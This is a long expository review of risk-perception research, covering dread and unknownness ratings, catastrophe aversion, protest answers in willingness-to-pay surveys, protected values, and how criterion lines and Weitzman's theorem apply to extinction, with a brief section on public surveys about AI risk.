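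Researchers can plot each hazard on a map using its two scores. The 2013 ratings put nuclear power, cars and X-rays in different parts of the map. The last two rows show how two earlier groups ranked them by risk among the 30 activities.

| | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreaded (1 to 7) | 5.28 | 2.56 | 2.49 |
| Kills many at once (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 4.10 | 2.01 |
| Delayed (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 2.23 | 5.74 |
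| Unknown to the people exposed (1 to 7) | 3.59 | 2.14 | 3.89 |
| Risk rank, League of Women Voters | 1 | 2 | 22 |
| Risk rank, experts | 20 | 1 | 7 |

Nuclear power scores extremely high on dread. In 1978 it also scored extremely high on unknownness, but by 2013 it had fallen to tenth of the 30 hazards on that measure. Cars and X-rays both arouse little dread, but cars are familiar, while X-rays cause delayed harm that patients know less about.

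In the early studies, dread was the better predictor of what people wanted from regulators. The higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they favoured.

These relationships are much weaker across individuals than across hazards. Across 30 hazards, average dread correlated with average perceived risk at 0.68. But when Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared 95 people's ratings of the same hazard, the correlation averaged only 0.19, and for nuclear power it was 0.24. Averaging can make a relationship look stronger by removing careless answers and personal quirks. Comparing individuals can make it look weaker, because if everyone dreads nuclear power, differences in dread can't explain much. The map is a better guide to how a group ranks technologies than to which of its members want stricter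 limits.

The 2013 results also cast doubt on the link between dread and strictness. Fox-Glassman and Weber fitted equations that predict perceived and acceptable risk from dread and unknownness. For an average technology, the equations give a perceived risk of 35.3 and an acceptable risk of 24.2, so people want it to be about 1.5 times safer. For a technology one point higher on dread, the figures are 39.7 and 26.8, and the ratio is still about 1.5. An extra point of unknownness lowers both figures and leaves the ratio unchanged. People thought dreaded technologies were riskier, but they didn't ask for a proportionally larger cut in risk. This may be because the survey's answers about how much safer each activity should be were erratic.

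### Where irreversibility enters

None of the nine scales concerns irreversibility. A longer list of 18 included risk to future generations and whether people could easily reduce the risk. Both grouped with dread, but neither is the same as irreversibility. For example, pollution that clears after 60 years can harm a later generation without being permanent, and an accident can permanently disable a worker without affecting any later generation.

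Because these ratings rise and fall with dread, the factor scores can't show whether people want stricter limits for permanent harm. Timothy Earle and Michael Lindell found that people who described industrial hazards in their own words did not mention future generations, but people did express concern for future generations when researchers supplied a scale for it. People may care about later generations without thinking to say so, or they may give a high rating because the question suggests they should. To measure irreversibility separately, researchers would have to describe two hazards that have the same death toll and dreaded qualities but differ in whether the damage is permanent.

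### Small accidents that people treat as warnings

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor caused no immediate deaths, but it led to stricter regulation, costlier reactors and reduced operation around the world. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suggested that people took it as a signal that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it.

They tested the idea by asking 21 women to rate ten invented accidents. Some were deadly but revealed little new, such as a bus skidding on ice (27 deaths) or a meteorite hitting a stadium (4,000). Others killed fewer people but suggested more trouble might follow, such as a partial meltdown contained inside a reactor (one death) or a mysterious illness among genetic engineers (ten). The women's ratings of suffering and grief closely followed the number of deaths. Their ratings of how much the accident would worry them, and of how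 much effort society should put into preventing another, followed how informative the accident was and were unrelated to the number of deaths.

In a second study, 78 students considered 30 hazards and imagined an accident from each that killed one or two people. They rated how much each accident would serve as a warning of similar or worse ones, and how serious it was overall. The warning ratings correlated at 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknownness and 0.92 with the two combined. They also correlated at 0.94 with seriousness, but the same students gave both ratings, so a general impression of each technology may have influenced both.

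The researchers concluded that no formula based only on the number of deaths can capture an accident's effect on society. Some analysts score the harm of an accident as N^*a*, where N is the number of deaths. Three Mile Island, with no deaths, scores zero for any positive *a* despite its effect on society.

Signal value is a good reason to spend money on preventing small but alarming accidents, but a weaker reason for a stricter limit, because regulators should first use what they learn from an accident to revise their estimate of the risk. Suppose engineers put the yearly risk of death for a plant's neighbours at 1 in 100,000, but there is a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the technology and the true risk is 1 in 100. The weighted average of the two risks is about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times HSE's ordinary limit for the public. A regulator can therefore refuse the plant without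 needing a special limit for unfamiliar technologies.

### Choosing between one large accident and many small ones

Catastrophe aversion means judging one accident that kills N people to be worse than N accidents that kill one person each. If people judge the harm of an accident that kills N people to be N^*a*, they are catastrophe-averse when *a* is above 1, neutral when it is 1, and more concerned about the separate accidents when it is below 1.

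Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed experiments in which people make such choices as if they were responsible for public safety. One of the experimenters was Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*. His results and three earlier ones show how the questions vary:

| Researchers | Participants | Choice | Result |
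|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984 | Several hundred students | Reduce accidents that kill one person, or accidents that kill 300 | More than 70% chose the single deaths |
| Hubert and colleagues, 1991 | 22 senior French officials | Probability at which 100 or 1,000 deaths is as bad as a 1 in 10 chance of 10 deaths | Strong catastrophe aversion |
| Jones-Lee and Loomes, 1995 | 222 people, on the London Underground | Whether 25–30 deaths in one accident are worse than in separate accidents | 20% thought one accident worse, 67% separate accidents |
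| Rheinberger, 2010 | Lay people and hazard experts | Accidents with 1 to 100 possible deaths | No catastrophe aversion in either group |

The students in 1984 preferred to tackle the single deaths even though, according to Rheinberger and Treich, the programme against large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. In the Underground survey, people said how strongly they agreed that the single accident was worse. If the 67% includes everyone who disagreed, some of them may have seen no difference. But when the researchers asked how to spend a safety budget, only 23% favoured preventing large accidents.

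The French officials had to supply probabilities. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would equate a 1 in 10 chance of 10 deaths with a 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000. Someone whose *a* was 2, the value implied by the Dutch line, would answer 1 in 1,000 for 100 deaths and 1 in 100,000 for 1,000. The officials were strongly averse to large accidents, but there were only 22 of them. They were also responsible for local safety, and may have been thinking of what would happen to them after a disaster.

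Rheinberger estimated *a* at 0.84 in an experiment on road accidents. At that value, six deaths in one crash count about as much as 4.5 deaths in separate crashes. When he questioned participants afterwards, they said officials should be held responsible for repeated small accidents but tended to attribute a rare large one to chance.

Of the 19 results in the review, 13 show people giving less weight to large accidents, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. This is considerable evidence against the claim that the public wants a steep criterion line, but some of the experiments are less relevant and should count for less.

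In one experiment by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, people decided how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% chance of dying, or give 50 northerners a 5% chance and 50 southerners a 15% chance. Both plans lead to ten expected deaths, and 52 of 53 people chose equal treatment. The review classes this as accepting catastrophe, because equal treatment makes the death toll more variable. But equal treatment only raises the standard deviation from 2.96 deaths to 3.00. The participants were almost certainly choosing fairness, since they nearly always named the plan they preferred as the fairer one.

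Wording can also reverse which option most people choose. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain programme, but when they described the same outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, which could leave all 600 to die. James Druckman later gave people both descriptions at once, and 43% chose the certain programme.

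### Why fear and choices about lives can disagree

Someone can rate nuclear power as terrifying and, without contradicting themselves, prefer preventing 300 scattered deaths to preventing one accident that kills 300. The rating reflects everything they associate with the technology, including secrecy, cancer and doubts about whether anyone understands it. The choice leaves out much of what makes people afraid, because the researcher fixes the number of deaths and the probability, often names no technology and removes any doubt about the estimates.

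People can also have good reasons to prefer sharing the same fate. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they each take a different plane, exactly one of them will die and three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a one in four chance that they all die; otherwise, they all survive. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but Schelling thought they should fly together.

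Destroying a whole town, unlike killing a family, harms people outside it. HSE gave this wider disruption as a reason to treat large accidents more strictly. The experiments hardly test that reason, because researchers typically told participants to consider the problem in isolation and ignore social costs. Most also involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Sunstein compares a certainty of 200 deaths with a one in a million chance that 200 million people die. Expected deaths are the same, but he would give priority to the second because losing two-thirds of the American population would do far more than a million times as much harm as losing 200 people. A survey about 30 deaths on the Underground provides little evidence of whether the public agrees.

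A regulator can count the wider damage from a large accident directly. Suppose an accident would kill 300 people and also cost £3 billion in evacuations and lost business. At £2 million per death, the deaths count for £600 million and the total is £3.6 billion, six times the figure for the deaths alone. Three hundred accidents that each killed one person and caused no such disruption would count for £600 million. The difference justifies spending more to prevent the large accident without assuming that its victims' lives are worth more, and anyone who doubts the £3 billion estimate can check it.

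### Good reasons and misleading feelings

Defenders of dread think it reflects considerations that matter, such as whether people consented, whether they can protect themselves and how far the damage would spread. If they're right, people should demand more protection when one of these gets worse, even if expected deaths stay the same. Critics think dread is a feeling that leads people to spend money on the wrong risks. They predict that frightened people will pay little attention to probability and will accept larger risks to avoid the one they fear.

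Researchers have tested the critics' predictions more thoroughly. The amount people would pay to avoid an electric shock barely changed with its probability. Chanel and Chichilnisky (2009), in *The influence of fear in decisions*, added a catastrophic outcome to a lottery and found that fear led some people to focus on it excessively. In a 2006 experiment on electricity generation, Kenshi Itaoka and colleagues similarly found that people attended to the number of deaths in a nuclear accident rather than to its probability. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, some Americans drove instead of flying, and fatal road crashes rose.

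The evidence for the defenders is harder to interpret. Itaoka's participants were averse to catastrophe in nuclear accidents, but Rheinberger's were not in road accidents, over which people have more control. That fits the defenders' prediction, but the nuclear accidents killed thousands of people and the road accidents at most six, so control may not explain the difference. Fox-Glassman and Weber's analysis of the 2013 survey also fits in linking involuntariness to perceived risk. But it showed that people rated controllable activities as riskier, by nearly 15 points for each step on the seven-point scale. With only 30 activities and nine overlapping scales, neither result is very secure.

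Three Mile Island supports the claim that accidents in dreaded technologies do wider damage, though much of that damage came from how the public and regulators reacted. Preventing such an accident saves money even if the fear is exaggerated, but reducing an unfounded fear might save the same money more cheaply.

After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, people living near a nuclear plant in China judged an accident there much more likely than before and the risk much less acceptable. Both sides can explain this change. The residents may have overreacted to vivid news, or they may reasonably have learned something about reactors.

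A better test would vary the qualities of a hazard one at a time. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* proposes showing people invented hazards in which catastrophic potential, scientific uncertainty and dread vary independently. Researchers could add consent and compensation, keep expected deaths the same, and see which changes lead people to demand a stricter limit. They could then tell participants how many other deaths could be prevented with the money the stricter limit would require. It would support the critics if people then withdrew their demand, and the defenders if people kept it and cited consent or fairness.

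Until someone does this, regulators can more easily justify accounting openly for consent, fairness and wider damage than adding a penalty for dread. A separate penalty could also count the same concern twice. If the limit for a plant's neighbours is already ten times stricter than for its workers because the neighbours had no choice, tightening it again because people dread involuntary risks would penalise the plant twice for the same lack of consent.

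### Placing artificial intelligence on the map

Researchers have applied the psychometric method to artificial intelligence, but with different scales. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 people in Germany on 71 short statements, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value.

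Perceived risk and benefit accounted for 96.4% of the differences in value between statements, with standardised weights of −0.504 for risk and +0.710 for benefit. So if one use of AI is seen as a standard deviation riskier than another, it needs about 0.7 standard deviations more perceived benefit for people to value it equally. The perceived likelihood of a development had no significant relation to its value. The fit is this close partly because the analysis compares averages, as the early maps of dread did.

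*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) used the same scenarios to compare 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial, and they gave risk less weight relative to benefit. The two groups largely agreed about medical diagnosis and criminal uses of AI, but differed over whether AI should decide legal cases or make political decisions. A more recent survey, *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), collected ratings of concern about twelve kinds of AI risk, and of perceived risk and willingness to adopt AI in ten situations.

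These surveys did not include scales for dread or unknownness, so they can't show whether people see AI as more like nuclear power or X-rays. A high risk score could come from either factor, or from something as ordinary as expected job losses. AI also has too many uses for a single point on a map of dread and unknownness to mean much. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had a similar problem with nuclear power, so they had people rate uranium mining, waste transport and reactor accidents separately, which hardly changed the two factors. Researchers could do the same for AI by asking separately about medical diagnosis, weapons and systems that act without supervision.

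## What a refusal to trade lives against benefits means

Most people who fear a technology will still say how much they would pay to make it safer, or how much risk they would accept, but some reject the question. In the 1997 British interviews, for example, 16 people would accept no extra risk of death to be cured of an injury.

People may refuse to trade lives against benefits in several ways. Someone who cares about safety may offer nothing for it because they think the company should pay. Asked how much compensation they would want for living beside a reactor, they may name an absurd sum or say that no sum would be enough. They may also leave the answer blank, or write that no risk of disaster from a dam or an AI system is acceptable. Economists call these protest answers if they think the person is rejecting the question instead of stating a value.

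### Sorting protests from true zeros

People can also bid zero sincerely, for example because a safety measure would not benefit them. Researchers usually ask people who bid zero for their reasons, then sort the bids into true zeros and protests.

Rankin and Robinson (2018), in *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies*, reviewed 38 surveys and found no agreed rule for doing this. Most researchers treated an objection to taxes as a protest, but they disagreed about other reasons:

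| Reason for paying nothing | Researchers who called it a true zero | Researchers who called it a protest |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't afford it" | Most | One survey |
| Distrust of the programme | A survey on adding folic acid to flour | A survey on rural development |
| Difficulty in putting a price on the benefit | One survey | Several surveys |

In the flour survey, one reason that counted as a true zero was "I am against universal additives in principle". That sounds more like a moral objection than a lack of interest in the benefit.

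Sorting true zeros from protests affects the price. Suppose researchers ask 100 people what they would pay to cut their yearly risk of death by 1 in 50,000. Sixty people bid an average of £50, 15 give true zeros and 25 protest, so the bids total £3,000.

| Treatment of the protests | Calculation | Mean bid | Value of a statistical life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | £3,000 ÷ 75 | £40 | £2 million |
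| Count them as zeros | £3,000 ÷ 100 | £30 | £1.5 million |

If ten of the true zeros came from people who said they couldn't afford to pay, an analyst who counted that reason as a protest would drop them too. That decision alone would raise the mean to about £46 and the value of a statistical life to £2.3 million.

Researchers who question only the people who bid zero miss protesters who offer money. Frey and Pirscher (2019), in *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, asked all 1,335 participants in a survey on farm animal welfare to explain their answers. They found that about a third were protesting in some way, and that most of these had offered money.

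### How common protests are

*Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation* (Meyerhoff and Liebe, 2010) analysed 254 samples from 157 studies. The average protest rate was 17.69%, according to *Economic benefits of aquatic invasive species management in freshwater systems*, which found a similar rate of 16% among the general residents it surveyed.

Refusal rates for risks to life depend heavily on the question. In the 1997 interviews, 16 people refused, about 10% of the sample. In the 1991 study, which let people opt for complete safety, 75% refused. In *Willingness to pay for an early warning system for infectious diseases*, a survey in several European countries, 14.8% of people offered nothing. The researchers classed 306 of these answers as protests, roughly 10% of everyone they asked. Most protesters said the system was the government's job. Protests made up 53.5% of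 the zero offers in Britain and 78.6% in Hungary.

Very high answers can distort a result even more. Finkel and Johnson (2018) asked people to value regulations that prolong life. The mean ranged from $5.5 million to $31.5 million, depending on whether and how outliers were excluded. Rankin and Robinson suggest that some people who name implausibly high sums may also be protesting.

### Protected values

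*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) proposes that many refusals come from rules about what a person may do, rather than from valuing the outcome very highly. A protected value is one that its holder will not trade for money or other benefits. People who hold one about forests tend to say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would make no difference to any forest. They also tend to say destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one.

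If an economist treats such a refusal as a price, that price must be infinite, and one infinite answer makes the mean infinite regardless of the other answers. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues question whether infinite value is a coherent idea. Someone who put an infinite value on life could never cross a road to collect a prize, because crossing carries some risk of death.

If a refusal to trade lives against benefits is a rule about actions, it is consistent with taking everyday risks. A woman can cross the road for an ice cream and still hold that a company may not endanger her for profit. She chooses the first risk herself, but the company would be imposing the second, so crossing the road doesn't show that her refusal is insincere.

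### Taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how people react when someone else weighs a life against money. In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock observed that people find it offensive, not just confusing, to be asked what their children are worth in money. A trade-off is taboo when it sets money or some other ordinary good against a value that a community treats as beyond comparison.

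In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) gave 228 people a story about a hospital manager. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. In the other, he had to choose which of two dying boys would receive the only available liver. Some participants read that he decided quickly, others that he agonised over it. They then rated his conduct, and the researchers combined the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

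| The manager's choice | Quick decision | Long deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Money or a child: he kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Money or a child: he saved the boy | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| One child or another (average for both outcomes) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People thought better of a manager who took a long time to choose which of two children to save, but deliberating over a child's life and money made them angrier with him, even if he saved the child. Merely considering the money seemed to count against him. Participants who read about the choice involving money were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign, which Tetlock and colleagues interpreted as an attempt to reaffirm their values.

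Not everyone reacts this way. In another experiment, student political activists judged whether people should be allowed to buy and sell things such as votes, transplant organs and adoption rights. Socialists, liberals and conservatives were outraged, but the libertarians, of whom there were only 12, were hardly bothered.

More time to think may help people understand a probability, but the hospital experiment suggests it may also make them angrier with whoever set the task, if the task looks like putting a price on their neighbours' lives. This evidence is indirect, because the participants judged a manager and did not set a price themselves.

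### Refusals that soften

If people literally mean that no benefit could be great enough, nothing a researcher adds to the question should change their answer. Baron and Leshner tested this in seven small experiments, mostly with students (*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, 2000).

In one study, 50 students considered 13 actions and said whether each was unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". They said so in 57% of cases overall. The rate was 80% for exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals and 88% for building a water system with pipes containing lead. When an interviewer asked for a benefit that would justify the action, the students could think of one for about half of their refusals, but they withdrew only about 10% of the refusals.

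In a later experiment, participants looked for exceptions to half of their answers, and refusals on those items fell from 48% to 34%. Refusals on the other items, which served as a control, stayed at about 47%. The exceptions people thought of were mostly exchanges of like for like, such as lives for lives or species for species. Earlier questions may have suggested these, because they included one about a vaccine that would kill 100 children and save 1,000.

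Refusals also depended on the benefit and the probability of harm. Forty-nine people played a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat, with possible harms ranging from stomach aches to deaths and extinctions. On average, 30% refused any chance of harm when the benefit was cheaper wheat farming in the United States, but only 19% did when the wheat would halve child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries. Even those who refused on principle approved a wheat whose benefit was certain in 43% of cases when the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, compared with 7.5% when it was 1 in 10.

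People with protected values may have treated a 1 in 10 million chance as zero, which would be compatible with refusing every real risk. Baron and Leshner checked this by also varying the amount of harm. People with protected values were more willing to allow one instance of a harm than 125, although a rule that ignores quantity should forbid both. Baron and Leshner concluded that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

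Other evidence suggests that people's responses depend on how a trade-off is presented. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when it is presented as a routine decision or a tragic choice between two sacred values. Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules affected their approval of a harmful decision when they judged it alone. When they judged two options side by side, total harm affected their judgments, but the distinction between doing harm and allowing it did not.

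However, many of these refusals are firmer than "weakly held" suggests. People maintained about 70% of the refusals that Baron and Leshner challenged in the controlled experiment. The experiment also challenged only refusals, and nobody asked people who had accepted a trade-off to think of cases in which it would be wrong. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports that people with strong protected values, who refuse such trade-offs, gave the same answers whether researchers described outcomes as gains or as losses, while the description easily swayed people with few such values.

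### Confusion, bargaining, complaint or principle

Researchers disagree about what a refusal means. It may be a mistake that an analyst should remove, a bargaining position, a complaint about who pays or decides, or a moral claim that nobody may buy the right to endanger others. Each explanation predicts something different:

| If the refusal is | it should |
|---|---|
| a mistake | disappear after a clearer explanation, or vary at random when the researcher asks again |
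| a bargaining position | weaken when the answer is private and cannot affect any deal |
| a complaint about who pays or decides | disappear when the plant's owner pays, or when residents get a vote |
| a moral claim | survive these changes, and apply equally to a plant in somebody else's town |

Mistakes do not explain most protests well. Frey and Pirscher concluded that protesters were not irrational or confused, and that many had moral reasons. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, found that people expressed disapproval consistently across several kinds of question. They concluded that these answers express an attitude rather than an economic value, even when they are sums of money. If so, an analyst shouldn't read a demand for £10 million as a price. Some refusals may still be the researcher's fault, and *What's bad is easy* warns that a badly worded question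 can shut out people who wanted to contribute.

Bargaining explains such refusals better in real negotiations, where exaggerating may win a better deal, than in an anonymous survey about an invented wheat, where people have little to gain by exaggerating. Baron and Leshner accept that people often falsely claim principles as a bargaining tactic, but cite an earlier experiment suggesting that protected values are not just posturing.

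Complaints about payment are common, as the answers about epidemic warnings show. Collins and Rosenberger (2007), in *Protest Adjustments in the Valuation of Watershed Restoration Using Payment Card Data*, describe people who ask why they should pay to clean up somebody else's pollution. This may be a reasonable view about responsibility, but it doesn't show how much pollution the person would tolerate.

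One objection to the moral claim is that every useful technology imposes some risk of death, so a rule against all such risks would forbid buses and hospitals as well as reactors. Defenders of the rule can narrow it to risks that people have not consented to, or that bring them no benefit. Someone who holds the narrower rule would accept some risks, and a researcher should be able to find out under what conditions.

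Few studies compare all four explanations. In *'When to take "no" for an answer'?*, Atkinson, Morse-Jones and colleagues (2012) added text to surveys on tropical wildlife and on risks to water supplies, meant to talk people out of protesting. The text significantly reduced the number of protest zeros, but some people may have changed their answers because they understood the question better, and others because they gave in. Researchers would learn more by changing one condition at a time, such as who pays.

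### Reporting the refusals

Researchers usually drop protesters. Rankin and Robinson quote the economist Myrick Freeman, who wrote that anyone who refuses to name a sum on ethical grounds "must be dropped" when calculating the mean. This makes some sense when estimating what people would pay, because a zero given in protest is not a price, but much less sense in a study of tolerance, where "no risk is acceptable" directly answers the question.

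Dropping protesters can also make the sample less representative. In the survey on epidemic warnings, protesters were older, poorer and less educated than other respondents. Analysts can try to correct for this, for instance by estimating each protester's bid from those of similar respondents. But that assumes the protester has a price, which someone with a moral objection denies.

Researchers can instead calculate how far the refusals could change the result. Suppose they ask 100 people whether they would tolerate a chemical plant at three levels of risk to each neighbour, and 25 say they won't accept any risk. Of the other 75 people, 60 would tolerate an annual risk of 1 in a million, 40 would tolerate 1 in 100,000 and 15 would tolerate 1 in 10,000.

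| Yearly risk of death | Support if refusers are dropped | Support if all refusers mean no | Support if all refusers would come round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 80% | 60% | 85% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 53% | 40% | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 15% | 40% |

A majority would tolerate a risk of 1 in a million and a majority would reject 1 in 10,000, however the analyst treats the refusals. Only the result for 1 in 100,000 depends on that treatment. An analyst who dropped the refusers would report that a majority would tolerate that risk, although only 40 of the 100 people said they would.

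These bounds don't show why people refused, so the study should also report the number of refusals, the reasons and any conditions that changed people's minds. If 20 of the 25 would accept the plant once its owner paid for an independent inspector, the regulator could require one, whereas a stricter limit might not satisfy them. If they would still refuse at 1 in 10 million, no feasible limit would persuade them, and elected politicians would have to decide whether to permit the plant despite their objection.

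Publishing refusals as a finding gives the regulator a less convenient result than a single number. Campaigners might also encourage people to refuse in the hope of blocking a project, although a count of refusals does not by itself block one.

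## Whether irreversible loss and extinction fit any of these scales

Regulators and researchers developed their methods for accidents that most people survive. If a limit for chemical plants turns out to be too lax, regulators can tighten it after an explosion. Nobody could correct a limit after human extinction, and perhaps nobody could after a permanent collapse of civilisation, so limits on these losses have to be right before one happens.

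### Extending a criterion line to everyone

The simplest way to get a figure for extinction is to extend a criterion line until it reaches the whole population, about 8 billion deaths. The British anchor, which HSE took from Canvey Island, is 50 or more deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. For a line with a slope of −*a*,

limit for N deaths = 1/5,000 × (50 ÷ N)^*a*

With a slope of −1, the limit for 8 billion deaths is 1.25 in a trillion a year. With the Dutch slope of −2, it is about 8 in a billion trillion. The table also includes a slope of −0.84, which corresponds to the exponent Rheinberger estimated for road accidents.

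| Slope | Yearly limit at 1,000 deaths | Yearly limit at 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| −0.84 | 1 in 62,000 | 1 in 39 billion |
| −1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 800 billion |
| −2 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 128 million trillion |

The slopes of −1 and −2 give limits that differ by a factor of 20 at 1,000 deaths and by a factor of 160 million at 8 billion deaths. Most experiments on catastrophe aversion involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so their results can't be used to choose a slope for an event millions of times larger. Even an error of 0.1 in the slope would change the limit for extinction more than sixfold.

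A criterion line also measures severity only by the number of deaths. With a slope of −1, the limit for a disaster that kills 80% of humanity is just 1.25 times as high as the limit for one that kills everybody. With a slope of −2, it is still only about 1.6 times as high. But survivors of the first disaster could rebuild, and no slope reflects the view that this matters a great deal.

### Behaviour and willingness to pay

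Starr's trial-and-error argument applies only to errors that people survive. There is no record of past human extinctions from which to infer what rate of extinction humanity tolerates.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) recounts a remark by the physicist Arthur Compton that may be the nearest thing to revealed tolerance. Before the first atomic bomb tests, scientists considered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. That is more than two million times the yearly limit set by a slope of −1. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made the figure up. Even if Compton meant it, the figure was one official's wartime judgement about a danger the public had never heard of.

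If people would pay £2 million to prevent one death, cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in a million is worth £16 billion, which governments could afford. At the same rate, removing a 1 in 10 chance of extinction would be worth £1,600 trillion, more than ten times what the world produces in a year. Long before that point, people's answers would depend on how much money they had rather than how bad they thought the loss would be. Future generations would lose their whole existence, but they can't offer any money to prevent it.

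### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman considered how much people today should give up to provide a little more consumption in an uncertain future in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He found that the standard method of valuing future losses can fail when a catastrophe has no clear upper limit.

The curvature of utility, or relative risk aversion, describes how much more an extra pound is worth to a poor person than to a rich one. Halving someone's consumption doubles the value of an extra pound to them if the curvature is 1, and quadruples it if the curvature is 2.

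Economists value an extra pound in the future by multiplying its value in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then adding up the results. The total is finite if the probability of terrible outcomes falls fast enough as they get worse. In a distribution with a fat tail, it falls too slowly. Suppose the chance that consumption halves *k* times is proportional to 1 ÷ *k*⁴. Between ten halvings and twenty, the probability falls 16-fold, but at a curvature of 2 the value of an extra pound rises about a million-fold. The worst outcomes then dominate the sum, which grows without limit.

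Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid because people have to estimate the chance of extreme events from limited experience that contains few or none of them. From 22 climate studies, he roughly estimated that gradual policies would leave a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming in about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C.

He made the total finite by adding something like a value of a statistical life for the extinction of civilisation or the natural world, rather than conclude that society should spend everything it has on prevention. The answer then depends critically on that value, which he described only as "presumably very big". An official deriving a tolerance for extinction this way would first have to know how bad extinction is.

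Millner (2013) reviews the replies in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, pointed out that an infinite value for the first extra pound doesn't justify unlimited spending. Someone dying of thirst might give almost anything for a first glass of water but very little for a hundredth. William Nordhaus objected that the theorem includes no policy choice, so it has no special consequences for policy.

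Millner thinks these objections work only if people can send resources to the future with certainty. Cutting emissions only makes a catastrophe less likely, and then the total can become infinite again. This happens at any curvature above 1.5 under the damage assumptions in Nordhaus's own model and one published estimate of the climate's sensitivity. Millner also rejects attempts to remove the fat tail.

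He does accept a third reply, that the value of an extra pound need not rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Economists can choose a formula that keeps this value finite, but they must decide how bad the worst outcome is, which is partly an ethical question. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details. The theorem therefore does little to justify tolerating no risk at all, but it does give good reason to distrust any figure that leaves out the worst outcomes.

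### Whether lay people see extinction as uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the last two was greater than the difference between the first two, because only extinction removes the whole human future, but he expected most people to disagree.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of this to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. The lesser catastrophe killed 80% of people. Most participants ranked the outcomes as expected, with extinction last, and then said which difference was greater. The table shows how many of them chose the difference between 80% and 100%, and so saw extinction as uniquely bad.

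| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| The catastrophe makes people infertile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants have a very long and far better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

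Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and suffering. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad in the versions with zebras and infertility, which made deaths and suffering less prominent, although the American result for infertility could have been due to chance.

The unprompted majority's answer is correct for someone who cares only about people alive today, because the deaths of 80% of them are worse than the deaths of the remaining 20%. But a one-paragraph reminder about the future doubled the share who disagreed with that answer, so probably many people had not thought about the future. The last version of the question is weaker evidence of what people would tolerate, because it assumes a future without war, crime or sadness, which no official can promise.

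### Numbness to scale

People also adjust too little for the number of lives at stake. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% among 185 Americans and 40% among 143 people in China.

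In a later experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered their median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. Extinction would kill 8,000 times as many people as the loss of the city. If only deaths count, someone who would give top priority to a 20% chance of losing the city should do the same for a 0.0025% chance of extinction.

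Teaching people the arithmetic did not help. Another group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probability by harm, and most passed the practice questions, but their median answer was 20%, compared with 22% for people with no training.

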